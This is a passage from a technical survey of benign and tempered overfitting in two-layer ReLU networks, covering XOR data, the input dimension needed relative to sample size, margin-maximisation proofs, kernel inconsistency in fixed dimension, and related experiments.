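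| Step | Active examples near +μ₁ | Active examples near −μ₁ | Total push along μ₁ so far | Active examples near +μ₂ | Active examples near −μ₂ | Total push along μ₂ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 128 | 122 | −6 |
| 2 | 250 | 120 | 140 | 0 | 128 | 122 |
| 3 | 250 | 120 | 270 | 122 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 250 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 250 | 120 | 1,830 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An active example labelled +1 adds its input to the weight vector, which keeps the neuron active on that example. An active example labelled −1 subtracts its input, which switches the neuron off for that example. If an example has not yet activated the neuron, its input has not been added or subtracted, so whether it activates the neuron later depends on how the weights move along the cluster means. After step 1, the neuron leans slightly towards +μ₁, enough to activate all the remaining inputs around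 +μ₁. From then on, 250 examples push it towards +μ₁ and 120 push it back.

Along μ₂, each example contributes to the neuron's update only once, and the contributions cancel. By step 15 the neuron responds strongly to new points around +μ₁ and hardly at all to those around ±μ₂. Other positive neurons, whose initial weights happened to lean towards −μ₁, come to respond to the fourth cluster in the same way, and the negative neurons split between +μ₂ and −μ₂.

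The proof follows this pattern. Averaged over the positive neurons that start with a lean towards +μ₁, the projection on μ₁ is at least of order α‖μ‖²t/√m after t steps. For most of the negative neurons, it is on average at most of order

(α‖μ‖²/√m)(1 + t√((log n)/n)).

The part that grows with t comes from flipped examples, which keep neurons of the wrong class active. It is small because these examples are nearly equal in number on the two sides of each pair of clusters. The positive neurons dominate on new points around μ₁ once t is large enough to outweigh the constant 1, which gives the lower limit of C·n^0.01 steps. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the neurons point in no useful direction after step 1 and along the cluster means by step 15.

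A leaky ReLU network can't specialise like this in the limit. Every example updates every neuron, so on near-orthogonal data all the positive neurons end up identical, and a single weight vector can't respond positively to new points around both +μ₁ and −μ₁. The flat half of the ReLU, which made the earlier proofs harder, lets different neurons learn different clusters because a neuron gets no update from examples that fall there.

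### Why d must exceed n⁵

Xu and colleagues' two assumptions combine into a severe requirement on the dimension. Substituting the lower bound on ‖μ‖² into the lower bound on d gives

d ≥ C·n² · C·n^0.51·√d.

Dividing by √d and squaring gives d ≥ C⁴·n^5.02.

The calculation behind the table explains the exponent 0.51. A neuron's initial lean is a difference of about √n examples, so it contributes about √n·‖μ‖² to the response to an input from the favoured cluster. Interference from the other examples' noise vectors contributes at most about n√d if their absolute values are added. The lean's contribution is larger if ‖μ‖² is above √n·√d, and the extra 0.01 covers logarithms and similar factors. If the interference had random signs, its size would be only √(nd), and ‖μ‖² above √d would be enough. Together with d ≥ C·n²‖μ‖², that would reduce the requirement on d to about n⁴.

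The signal is much stronger than good prediction requires. The assumptions make n‖μ‖⁴/d at least of order n^2.02, whereas a value moderately above one would give a small test error. The excess signal is needed for the training analysis, where neurons must choose a direction based on √n of the n examples. It also requires a larger dimension, because the flipped labels stay memorised only if d is large compared with the signal. In related work on the same XOR data with a stronger signal, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett stopped training early and obtained a network that predicts well while its training error stays near the noise rate, so it does not overfit.

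The proof also requires the limit of √n steps. Up to that point, Xu and colleagues can show that all the examples have almost the same influence g_i on the updates. The earlier theorems needed only a large constant bound on how unequal these influences are. That isn't enough here, presumably because unequal influence could outweigh a difference of √n examples. They leave open what the network predicts as training continues indefinitely. The KKT theorem, which gives a linear boundary, doesn't answer this question for ReLU because it covers only leaky ReLU.

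Grokking can occur without a hidden layer that learns features. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model trained by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. The training error becomes small early, but the test error stays above a constant until much later, when it also becomes small. In the XOR problem, training uses no such penalty, and prediction improves because the neurons change direction.

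### XOR with a separate signal patch

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studied the same question for the convolutional networks of the previous section. Each input again has a signal patch and a Gaussian noise patch with standard deviation σ_p. The signal is +u or −u for true label +1 and +v or −v for true label −1, where u and v have equal length ‖μ‖, and the noise is perpendicular to both. The angle θ between u and v need not be 90°. A small constant fraction of the labels is flipped.

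For cos θ below 1/2, the dimension condition is only

d ≥ C·max(n², n‖μ‖²/σ_p²),

up to logarithms. Gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen level. The clean test error is at most of order exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d)) when n‖μ‖⁴ is above a constant times σ_p⁴d, and it is above a constant when n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller constant times σ_p⁴d. The threshold is the same as for convolutional networks on data with a linear rule, so in this model the XOR labels cost nothing extra.

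The difference between n² and n⁵ comes from the separate patches. In a fully connected network, the noise in an input initially determines which neurons respond to it, so a neuron starts out active on only about √n more examples from one cluster than from the other. A convolutional filter processes the signal patch by itself. If w·u is positive at the start, the filter is active on the signal patch of every example with +u and on none with −u. About n/4 examples therefore push it in one direction from the first step, opposed only by examples with flipped labels, and interference between noise patches can't reverse that direction.

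The restriction on the angle comes from the loss-ratio bound. When u and v are not perpendicular, examples with signal v also change a filter's projection on u, with relative strength cos θ. Meng and colleagues prove that no example has more than about twice the influence of another, so the examples with signal u are guaranteed to outweigh those with signal v only if 2 cos θ is below one.

For larger cos θ, the proof approximates the examples' actual influences by a sequence of independent terms. Random differences between examples then average out, so they don't need a worst-case bound. For any two large groups of examples, the ratio of their total influences matches the ratio of their sizes to within about 1/√n, which allows 1 − cos θ to be as small as about 1/√n.

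The sharper comparison requires stricter conditions elsewhere. The dimension d must be at least of order n³m³‖μ‖²/σ_p², up to logarithms, and ‖μ‖(1 − cos θ) must be at least of order σ_p·m. Together, these conditions require d to be at least about n³m⁵ for a fixed angle θ, and about n⁴m⁵ at the smallest angle allowed. With 1,000 examples and 40 filters per class, these are about 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ dimensions.

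The factor of n also disappears from the threshold in this regime. Good prediction requires ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² to be above about m²σ_p⁴d. This is because the theorem prescribes larger starting weights, whose random response to a new noise patch is greater than that of the memorised noise and doesn't average out as n grows.

Meng and colleagues' simulations suggest that the simpler threshold holds more widely. They used cos θ = 0.8, which is outside the range of their first theorem, with 40 filters per class and 10% flipped labels. In one set of runs they fixed d at 200 and varied n from 4 to 598, and in the other they fixed n at 80 and varied d from 10 to 406. The boundary between good and poor test accuracy followed a constant value of n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d), including where n exceeded d. But they report only test accuracy, so the runs don't show whether networks in such low dimensions also fitted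 the flipped labels.

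## 2023 to 2026: dimension proportional to sample size

Standard image datasets have fewer input coordinates than training examples, so d is far below n². The table uses the full training sets, with ImageNet photographs at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels.

| Dataset | Input dimension d | Training examples n | d/n | Largest n for which d ≥ n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 0.013 | 28 |
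| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.061 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,281,167 | 0.12 | 387 |

Even without constants and logarithms, a theorem that needs d ≥ n² covers a training set of at most 28 handwritten digits. The ratios also overstate how high-dimensional the data are, because neighbouring pixels are alike and images vary strongly in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues consider data of fixed dimension often more realistic than the data in most of the theory. Frei and colleagues had left open what happens when n exceeds d. In 2024, Karhadkar, George and colleagues took the first large step towards that case by lowering the required dimension from order n² to order n.

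### The theorem

The data follow the standard model with Gaussian noise perpendicular to μ, and k of the n training labels are wrong. The network has m leaky ReLU neurons, half with output weight +1 and half with −1. Gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), trains the first layer. As before, γ is the leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs (α in the paper), and α is the step size.

The step size must be at most about 1/(mnd), and each starting weight vector must have length at most about √γ/(m√d), which keeps the starting outputs at most of order one. This limit on the starting weights is much looser than the one in Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett's theorem. For n = m = 1,000 and d = 10 million, their theorem requires starting weights with a standard deviation of at most 10⁻¹⁹. With output weights rescaled to match, the new limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for γ = 1/2.

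Karhadkar and colleagues proved three results, each of which holds with high probability over the training data and requires only that the input dimension d be at least Cn, where n is the sample size. Here C stands for large constants and c for small ones.

- If k ≤ cγ²n and ‖μ‖² ≥ Cd/k, the network fits every label and its clean test error is at most exp(−cγ²d/k).
- If k is at most a constant fraction of n, and above a constant that depends on γ, the clean test error is at least exp(−Cd/(γk)).
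- If ‖μ‖² ≤ cγ³, the network fits every label and its clean test error is at least 1/8.

The third result is of little use for understanding memorisation, because ‖μ‖² is below √(d/n) in this range, where Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound implies that every method predicts poorly.

### Approximate margin maximisation

The proof replaces the loss-ratio bound with a bound on the length of the weights. Karhadkar and colleagues call a training method approximately margin-maximising, with factor M, if on every linearly separable training set it gives each example a margin of at least one using weights no longer than M‖w*‖, where w* is the max-margin linear classifier for that set, including any noisy labels. The definition compares the network's weights with those of a linear classifier, although the network itself is not linear.

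*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) had already shown that overfitting is benign when the network's margin is within a constant factor of the maximum, but its result, for inputs on a sphere, still required d of order n².

For the leaky ReLU network, gradient descent on the hinge loss achieves M = C/(γ√m), whatever the angles between the training inputs. The proof adapts the classical argument that the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers, stops making mistakes on separable data. Call an example active at a given step if its margin is below one. Let U be the number of active examples, added up over all the steps so far. Each active example has two effects:

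- It raises the squared length of the weights, ‖W‖², by at most 4α. An update along an example lengthens the weights in proportion to the margin they already give it, and that margin is below one.
- It raises the weights' alignment with w*, Σ_j a_j w_j·w*, by at least αγm. The classifier w* gives every example a margin of at least one, and every neuron responds to every example with a slope of at least γ.

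The alignment can never exceed √m‖w*‖‖W‖. Leaving out the small starting weights, this means that αγmU ≤ 2√m‖w*‖√(αU), and therefore

U ≤ 4‖w*‖²/(αγ²m) and ‖W‖ ≤ 4‖w*‖/(γ√m).

The number of updates is finite, so training stops with every label fitted, including the flipped ones. A network that only copies w* has weights of length 2‖w*‖/((1 + γ)√m). For γ = 1/2, the trained weights are at most six times that length.

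This proof does not work for ordinary ReLU, because a neuron with slope zero on an active example adds nothing to the alignment. George and colleagues' ReLU network, trained with the same loss on the same kind of data, could leave the flipped labels unfitted when the signal was strong.

The argument does not depend on how one example's influence compares with another's, so it allows one example to be active thousands of times and another only once. The proofs based on loss ratios have to rule this out.

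### Singular values instead of inner products

Short weights limit how much noise a classifier can memorise. The calculation is easiest for a linear classifier, which Karhadkar and colleagues present first. Let Z be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training noise vectors z_i. Its singular values are the factors by which Z stretches vectors in the span of its rows. As in linear regression, for Gaussian noise they all lie between about √d − √n and √d + √n. They are therefore all of order √d when d/n is a constant greater than 1. At d = 4n, for example, they lie between about 0.5√d and 1.5√d for any n.

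The lower limit on the singular values gives an upper bound on ‖w*‖. The vector μ/‖μ‖² gives each correct example a margin of +1 and each flipped one a margin of −1. Now add a vector u, perpendicular to μ, whose inner product with z_i is 2y_i for the k flipped examples and zero for the others. Every margin is then one. The smallest singular value guarantees that such a u exists with squared length at most Ck/d, so

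‖w*‖² ≤ 1/‖μ‖² + Ck/d.

The upper bound on the singular values implies that the trained classifier must use the signal. Suppose the signal contributed less than 1/2 to the margins. The noise part u of the weights would then have to contribute at least 1/2 for each of the n − k correct examples. Summing the squares gives (n − k)/4 ≤ ‖Zu‖² ≤ Cd‖u‖², so ‖u‖² would be at least cn/d. But the weights have norm at most M‖w*‖, so ‖u‖² is at most about M²k/d when the signal is strong. These bounds contradict each other if k is a small enough fraction of n.

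Memorising the noise in all n examples takes a squared length of order n/d, while memorising it only in the flipped examples takes order k/d. Keeping the weights short forces the network to memorise the noise only in the flipped examples. On a new point, the signal contributes at least 1/2, and the noise part adds a random term with standard deviation ‖u‖, which is at most of order M√(k/d). The error is therefore at most exp(−cd/(M²k)).

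For the network, the smaller of its responses to μ and −μ replaces the signal's contribution, and the total length of the neurons' noise parts replaces ‖u‖. Adding over neurons introduces a factor of √m, which cancels the 1/√m in M, so the result does not depend on the width.

The lower bound for linear classifiers doesn't depend on the training method. To fit a flipped label, a linear classifier needs the noise part of the input to outweigh the signal's contribution, s. Over all k flipped examples this gives ks² ≤ Cd‖u‖², so s/‖u‖ is at most of order √(d/k). No linear classifier that reproduces k flipped labels can therefore have a clean test error below about exp(−Cd/k), however strong the signal. The proof for the network also uses the way gradient descent spreads updates over the neurons. Apart from constants, the exponents in the network's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of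 1/γ³, where γ is the slope. This factor is 8 for γ = 1/2 and 1,000 for γ = 0.1.

### Why n² was an artefact

The singular values capture how positive and negative inner products cancel. Take n = 1,000 and d = 100,000, and give every example equal weight. Adding absolute values, the interference on one example comes to about 2.5 times its own term. The sum of the squared interference over all the examples, however, is at most

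n(2√(n/d) + n/d)²,

measured in units of an example's own term. This is about 44, so for any choice of labels, no more than 44 of the 1,000 examples can have interference as large as their own term. Someone who chose the labels after seeing the inputs could swamp a few examples but not most of them, because there are about 500,000 inner products and only 1,000 signs to choose.

The new proof needs only bounds on sums over many examples, which hold when d ≥ Cn, whereas a loss-ratio proof has to allow for the worst case on every example.

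Karhadkar and colleagues assume that the flipped examples are chosen independently of the true labels. The singular values don't depend on the labels, though, so the argument for the upper bound works even if an adversary picks the k flips after seeing every input. When d is below order n², such an adversary can make some examples influence the classifier much more than others, but this does not prevent harmless memorisation.

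### A small error that does not vanish

If 5% of the labels are wrong and d = 4n, then d/k is 80 whatever the sample size. The bounds therefore keep the clean test error between two positive constants, so overfitting is tempered, although the error may be tiny.

Karhadkar and colleagues deal with this by fixing a tolerance ε. They call overfitting (ε, δ)-benign if, for all large enough n, the network fits every label and its error is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove this for d ≥ Cn log(1/ε), so lowering ε from 1% to one in a million triples the required dimension. No fixed ratio d/n works for every ε, so strictly benign overfitting with a constant share of wrong labels requires d/n to grow without limit, though any rate of growth is enough, even d = n log log n.

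The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but for the max-margin linear classifier one can calculate the error exactly in the proportional regime. Suppose that the signal is strong, that a fraction η of the labels are wrong, and that the noise part of the weights has length one. Let t be the signal's contribution to the margin of a correct example. Such weights can give every training example a margin of κ if, for some t,

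(1 − η)·H(κ − t) + η·H(κ + t) < d/n, where H(a) is the mean of max(0, a + G)²

and G is a standard Gaussian variable. The max-margin classifier has the largest possible κ, and its clean test error is the probability that G exceeds the corresponding t.

| d/n | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 3% | 16% |
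| 4 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 10 | below 0.0000001% | 0.002% | 1% |

With 5% wrong labels, memorisation does very little harm at two input dimensions per training example and practically none at ten. With 20% wrong labels, it takes about ten dimensions per example to bring the error near 1%. The same kind of law holds for a leaky ReLU network, with a constant in the exponent that depends on γ and may be worse.

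### Signal strength, separability and other losses

The new theorem doesn't imply the older ones, because Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett need a signal with ‖μ‖² below about d/n, whereas Karhadkar and colleagues need ‖μ‖² above about d/k, which is larger. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) notes that the strong-signal regime was the least understood for linear classifiers too, although a stronger signal should make benign overfitting easier.

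The condition ‖μ‖² ≥ Cd/k requires a stronger signal when fewer labels are wrong. This odd requirement comes from how the theorem is stated. Its proof gives an exponent of order γ²·min(‖μ‖², d/k) whenever ‖μ‖² is above d/n times a constant that depends on γ. The proof still does not cover every signal strong enough for prediction. With n = 1,000, d = 100,000 and constants set to one, prediction becomes possible at ‖μ‖² of about 10, but the proof applies only from about 100. Between these values, Wang and Thrampoulidis's theorem covers linear classifiers, but neither of these network theorems applies.

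Karhadkar and colleagues name linear separability as the main remaining restriction. If d is at least n, the inputs in this model are linearly independent, so a linear classifier can fit any labels. If d is less than n, separability depends on the labels. Thomas Cover showed that random labels typically stop being separable at n = 2d. By the formula above with κ = 0, data with a strong signal stay separable until n is about 6d for 5% wrong labels and 2.7d for 20%. Up to that point the leaky ReLU network still fits every label with weights of small norm, since that part of the proof needs only separability. But when d is less than n, the matrix Z no longer has n nonzero singular values, so the bound on w* fails, and so does the test error bound that depends on it. At CIFAR-10's d/n ratio of 0.061, a linear classifier could fit only about 1% of wrong labels, even in this idealised model.

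Karhadkar and colleagues leave other loss functions to future work, but a short calculation covers the limit of training with the logistic loss. By Lyu and Li's theorem, gradient flow that fits all the labels ends at a KKT point. At such a point, ‖W‖² equals the sum of the strengths λ_i, because only examples with a margin of exactly one have λ_i > 0. When the output weights are ±1, the alignment with w* is at least γm Σ_i λ_i, by the same reasoning as before, so ‖W‖ ≤ ‖w*‖/(γ√m). Every KKT point of a leaky ReLU network therefore meets the definition of approximate margin maximisation on separable data, and the error bound for d ≥ Cn follows without assuming near-orthogonality.

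Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, proved that the weights of a fixed-width leaky ReLU network trained by gradient descent converge in direction, and derived sufficient conditions for benign overfitting from an error bound for the limiting direction. Earlier proofs of convergence in direction covered only gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Hashimoto gives this gap as the reason earlier results needed nearly orthogonal data. The hinge-loss theorem is an exception because training stops after finitely many steps and the proof needs no limiting direction.

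### Fewer dimensions than examples

A nonlinear network can fit noisy labels even when d < n. Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer fitted random labels on CIFAR-10, where d is far below n. It is harder to establish whether such a network still predicts well, and the evidence for this is less encouraging.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy responses that depend on a single direction in input space. They trained both layers by gradient flow on the squared error. They let n and d grow in proportion and then made the network wide, with n/(md) fixed. This ratio is 0.3 in their main illustration, which gives the network about three first-layer weights per example. At that ratio, n exceeds d once there are more than three neurons. They replaced the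 fitting errors with Gaussian random functions with the same means and covariances, and solved the resulting equations with methods from statistical physics.

The solution has three stages, with time t measured in units that don't depend on the width:

- While t is of order one, the network learns the relevant direction. Training and test errors fall together.
- While t is large but well below m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
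- Once t reaches order m, the two errors separate. The training error goes to zero, so the network fits the noise, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data.

Interpolation is therefore harmful here because the network loses the direction it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Wider networks start to overfit later, because the last stage begins at a time proportional to m. Fitting the noise also requires the sum of the absolute output weights to grow from order one in the first stage to order √m. The equations describe the Gaussian version exactly and match real networks well in simulations, and two simple rigorous results support the time scales. This does not contradict the theorem for d ≥ Cn, which concerns classification and a signal that a linear rule can use.

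*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) questions whether interpolation is the right thing to study. Gradient descent needs many steps to fit noisy labels, and practitioners often stop long before that. With a large step size, it also can't settle at solutions where the loss curves too sharply. For two-layer ReLU networks that stop at flat solutions without interpolating, the paper shows that flatness leads to good prediction, but that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. In the theory of interpolating networks, by contrast, high input dimension helps by making memorised noise harmless.

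The closest recent experiment on real images uses deeper networks. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected ReLU networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, after changing 30% of the training labels (about 15,000) to a wrong class. The smallest network had about 3.7 million weights and the largest about 14.4 million. The smaller two trained for a million passes through the data, and the largest for 100,000.

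All three networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as well as the correct ones. They learned the correctly labelled images first, within 100 to 300 passes, and the mislabelled ones much later. Their test losses differed:

| Hidden layers | Test loss while fitting the wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | rises, with no later recovery |
| 4 | neither rises nor recovers |
| 6 | rises until about 7,000 passes, then falls |

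Kubo and colleagues call the last case benign overfitting because the test loss falls again after the network has fitted the noise. This is a weaker criterion than the error approaching its lowest possible value. They also compared the average hidden activations of correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The averages moved apart during training, most strongly in the layers near the output, and less in the network with two hidden layers than in the deeper ones. Depth may therefore let a network isolate mislabelled examples in a way a single hidden layer can't, but the experiment didn't include a network with one hidden layer. It also varied depth and the number of weights together, so it can't separate their effects.

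Some positive results for trained networks with a single hidden layer hold with d far below n, in regression with inputs uniform on a sphere. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) only needs the dimension to grow logarithmically. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that the training error and the excess risk can both vanish as n grows while d stays fixed.

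## 2022 to 2026: low and fixed dimension

In most applications, the input dimension d stays fixed while the sample size n grows, as when more photographs of the same resolution are added to a dataset. Even a theorem that requires only d ≥ Cn therefore stops applying once n is large enough. Mallinar and colleagues argued in 2022 that this fixed-dimension limit is the realistic one to study, and that networks trained to interpolation usually show tempered overfitting there.

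### Evidence that overfitting is usually tempered

They trained a Wide ResNet, a deep convolutional network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a fraction η of the training labels. As the training set grew, the clean test error settled at a level that rose with η. Across their classification experiments, the limiting error plotted against η was close to a straight line of slope one, so the clean test error was about η, as it is for the nearest-neighbour rule. They did not explain the slope.

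A much simpler task gave the same result. Inputs were drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and every input had the true label +1. Some of the labels were then flipped, and a three-layer ReLU network was trained until it fitted them all. Even with 360,000 examples, the network did not learn that the true label is always +1.

The large-sample limit of the test error can be calculated for kernel regression. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²v/(1 − v), where v depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues λ_i decay. If λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, replacing the sums in the definition of v by integrals gives v = 1 − 1/α for any large n, so the noise adds (α − 1)σ² and more data doesn't reduce this. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), has α = (d + 1)/d when the data fill a d-dimensional region, and the tangent kernel of a wide ReLU network has the same exponent on a d-dimensional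 sphere. The excess error then tends to σ²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions.

The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and its test error grows without limit. Any fixed positive ridge penalty brings the error to zero for all of these kernels, but then the model no longer interpolates.

The calculation approximates the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, and its result is inaccurate in one dimension. There, the function fitted with the Laplace kernel approaches straight lines between neighbouring data points. A fraction t of the way along such a line, the noise has variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²). This averages 2σ²/3, whereas the formula gives σ², though overfitting is tempered in both cases.

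### Why interpolating kernels fail in fixed dimension

Rigorous proofs of the failure began earlier. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, showed that in any fixed odd dimension, the error of the minimum-norm interpolating function for the Laplace kernel stays above a positive constant however large the sample. This holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data.

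The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. Neighbours among n points in d dimensions are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the fitted function can't change much over a small fraction of this distance. The function's error at each training point equals the label noise there, so it is also wrong throughout a small ball around the point. In three dimensions, with 1,000 points in a unit cube, the spacing is about 0.1, and balls of radius 0.03 around all the points fill 11% of the cube. With a million points, the balls are ten times narrower and a thousand times more numerous, so they still fill 11%.

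If the kernel is much narrower than the spacing between training points, the fitted function falls back to zero almost everywhere between them, so its error stays above a positive constant unless the true function is itself zero.

The volume argument weakens quickly as d rises, because balls whose radius is 0.3 times the spacing fill only about 0.0015% of a ten-dimensional cube. Its lower bound on the error therefore shrinks much faster with d than the σ²/d that Mallinar and colleagues calculated.

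Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, reached the same conclusion for a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, including the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels. They placed the training inputs on a regular grid on a circle, or on a product of circles for d > 1, which let them write the error exactly in terms of the kernel's Fourier series. A narrower kernel reduces the error from noise but fits the true function worse, and no width brings both errors to zero.

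*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) showed that fitting noise can leave a constant error even without exact interpolation. It measures a function's roughness by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the squared sizes of its derivatives up to order s. For s between d/2 and 3d/4, a function keeps a constant error if its training error is below the noise variance σ² by a constant fraction and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest that interpolation requires. Kernel gradient flow stopped at any time and kernel ridge regression with any penalty both meet the norm condition, so they keep a constant error once they fit a constant share of the noise. The paper extends the result to the tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth.

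In these proofs, the dimension matters only through the volume of the balls, and the balls fill a fixed share of the volume only because the fitted function changes slowly. The argument would not apply to a function that returned to the truth much more quickly away from each noisy point.

### A constant label in one dimension and in many

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) returned to the task in which every true label is +1, and proved results for two-layer ReLU networks at both ends of the range of dimensions. Their networks have bias terms,

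f(x) = Σ_j a_j φ(w_j·x + b_j),

and all the weights and biases count towards the norm. Training with the logistic loss leads to a KKT point of the max-margin problem, as for networks without biases.

In one dimension, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and n large, every KKT point has a clean test error between a constant times η⁵ and a constant times √η. For η = 0.1 and constants of one, this range is 0.001% to 32%. If the KKT point is also a local minimum of the norm, the error lies between two constant multiples of η. Both results hold for any width at which the network can fit the labels.

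The linear law comes from isolated flipped points. When a flipped point labelled −1 lies between two training points labelled +1, the network's output at a local minimum runs in a straight line from exactly −1 at the flipped point to exactly +1 at the next point, because any other shape could be replaced by a nearby one with a smaller norm. The line crosses zero halfway, where the nearest-neighbour rule switches from one label to the other. The share of the interval misclassified around such points is proportional to η and doesn't shrink as n grows.

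For a general KKT point, the proof guarantees only that there is a mistake somewhere in any run of five consecutive flipped labels, and such runs occur with frequency η⁵.

Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro on minimum-norm networks that interpolate noisy real-valued data with one-dimensional inputs. These networks overfit in a tempered way under absolute error but catastrophically under squared error.

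In high dimension the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the theorem of Kornowski and colleagues requires

d ≥ C·n² log(n/ε) log(n/δ).

It also requires η to be below a constant, and the trained network to be a KKT point whose squared norm is at most C/√η times the smallest possible, for some constant C. The clean test error is then at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Because ε appears inside a logarithm, the error bound falls exponentially as d grows with n fixed.

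Gradient flow is guaranteed to reach only a KKT point, which may not have a nearly minimal norm. With the output weights fixed at ±1, Kornowski and colleagues proved benign overfitting for every KKT point, but under much stricter conditions. Their proof requires a noise rate η of at most a constant divided by m², where m is the width, a sample size n at least of order m, and an input dimension d at least of order n⁴m⁴, up to logarithms. For 10 neurons and 1,000 examples, d must be at least on the order of 10¹⁶. They regard the dependence on the width as a limitation of the proof.

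### Why the bias terms matter

When the true label is always +1, the network can get most labels right with the smallest parameter norm by outputting a positive constant. Suppose the n inputs have length one and are exactly perpendicular to each other. A neuron with w = 0 and a = b = 1 outputs 1 everywhere and adds 2 to the squared norm of the parameters. One more neuron, with a negative output weight and w pointing along the sum of the flipped inputs, can fit the k flipped labels. It has to lower the output by 2 on each of those inputs, which adds at least 4√k to the squared norm. With k = 10, the total is about 15, however many correct labels there are.

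Without a bias term, the network has to memorise the correctly labelled examples as well as the flipped ones. Memorising the n − k correct examples adds at least 2√(n − k) to the squared norm, and memorising the k flipped ones adds at least 2√k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the two bounds add up to about 69. A network close to the minimum norm therefore can't memorise the correct examples and has to use its biases. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows like 1/√η as η falls, which explains why the theorem tolerates a larger excess norm when fewer labels are wrong.

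On a new input, the bias contributes +1. The neuron that memorised the flipped examples changes the output by a random amount, at most about 2√(k/d) in size, because the new input is nearly perpendicular to those examples. The error of this idealised solution is roughly exp(−d/(8k)). The d ≥ Cn theorem for leaky ReLU networks has the same dependence on d/k, so the n² in the condition on d could again come from the proof technique.

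Networks without bias terms can do no better than chance on clean test data. Kornowski and colleagues proved that if such a network has two neurons and fits at least one flipped label, its clean test error is at least 1/2. One neuron needs a negative output weight to fit the negative, flipped label, so only the other neuron can make the output positive. Without a bias, that neuron responds to only half of the sphere. For exactly perpendicular inputs, Kornowski and colleagues also constructed KKT points of large networks with a clean test error of at least 1/2 − 2^(−k), where k is the number of flipped labels. For k = 10, this bound is about 0.499.

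A third result in the paper is a lower bound of 2^(−m) on the error of every network of width m without biases. This bound can't hold as stated, because two neurons with weights w and −w and output weights of +1 compute |w·x|, which is positive almost everywhere on the sphere.

Wide networks without biases can approximate a constant by spreading their neurons over all directions. But each neuron's average output on the unit sphere is only about 0.4‖w‖/√d, so an average network output of 1 requires a squared norm of at least 5√d. In a million dimensions that is 5,000, compared with 69 for memorising a thousand examples one by one. High dimension makes memorised labels interfere less with predictions at new points, but for this task it also increases the norm that a network without biases needs to represent the true function, so minimising the norm favours memorisation.

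### Between one dimension and n²

Kornowski and colleagues left open every fixed dimension above one and every d that grows more slowly than n². They explored this gap with experiments on the same task. They trained two-layer networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples, with 5% to 50% of the labels flipped. They used stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss for 20,000 passes through the data and averaged each result over ten random seeds. Every network fitted all of its labels, and training for 100,000 passes did not change the results.

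As d increased relative to n, the curve of clean test error against the noise rate η moved from nearly a straight line towards zero, with no sharp threshold. The error approached zero first at low noise rates, and for η close to one half it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension tested.

Width had little effect. With 500 examples and d set to 250, 2,000 or 10,000, networks of 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same curves, although the larger has 60 times as many parameters. A three-layer network also behaved much like the two-layer ones.

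The largest of these dimensions, 10,000, is 20 times the number of examples but only 4% of n². The shift towards benign overfitting therefore happens far below the dimension the theorem requires, as the results for d proportional to n would suggest. However, the task is very easy because the best prediction doesn't depend on the input. The experiments don't show how the transition depends on d when the network also has a signal to learn.

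### Narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues showed that benign overfitting is possible even in one or two dimensions if the fitted function is a smooth estimate of the true function plus a narrow spike at each training point, which is the form that wide lazy networks produce in high dimension.

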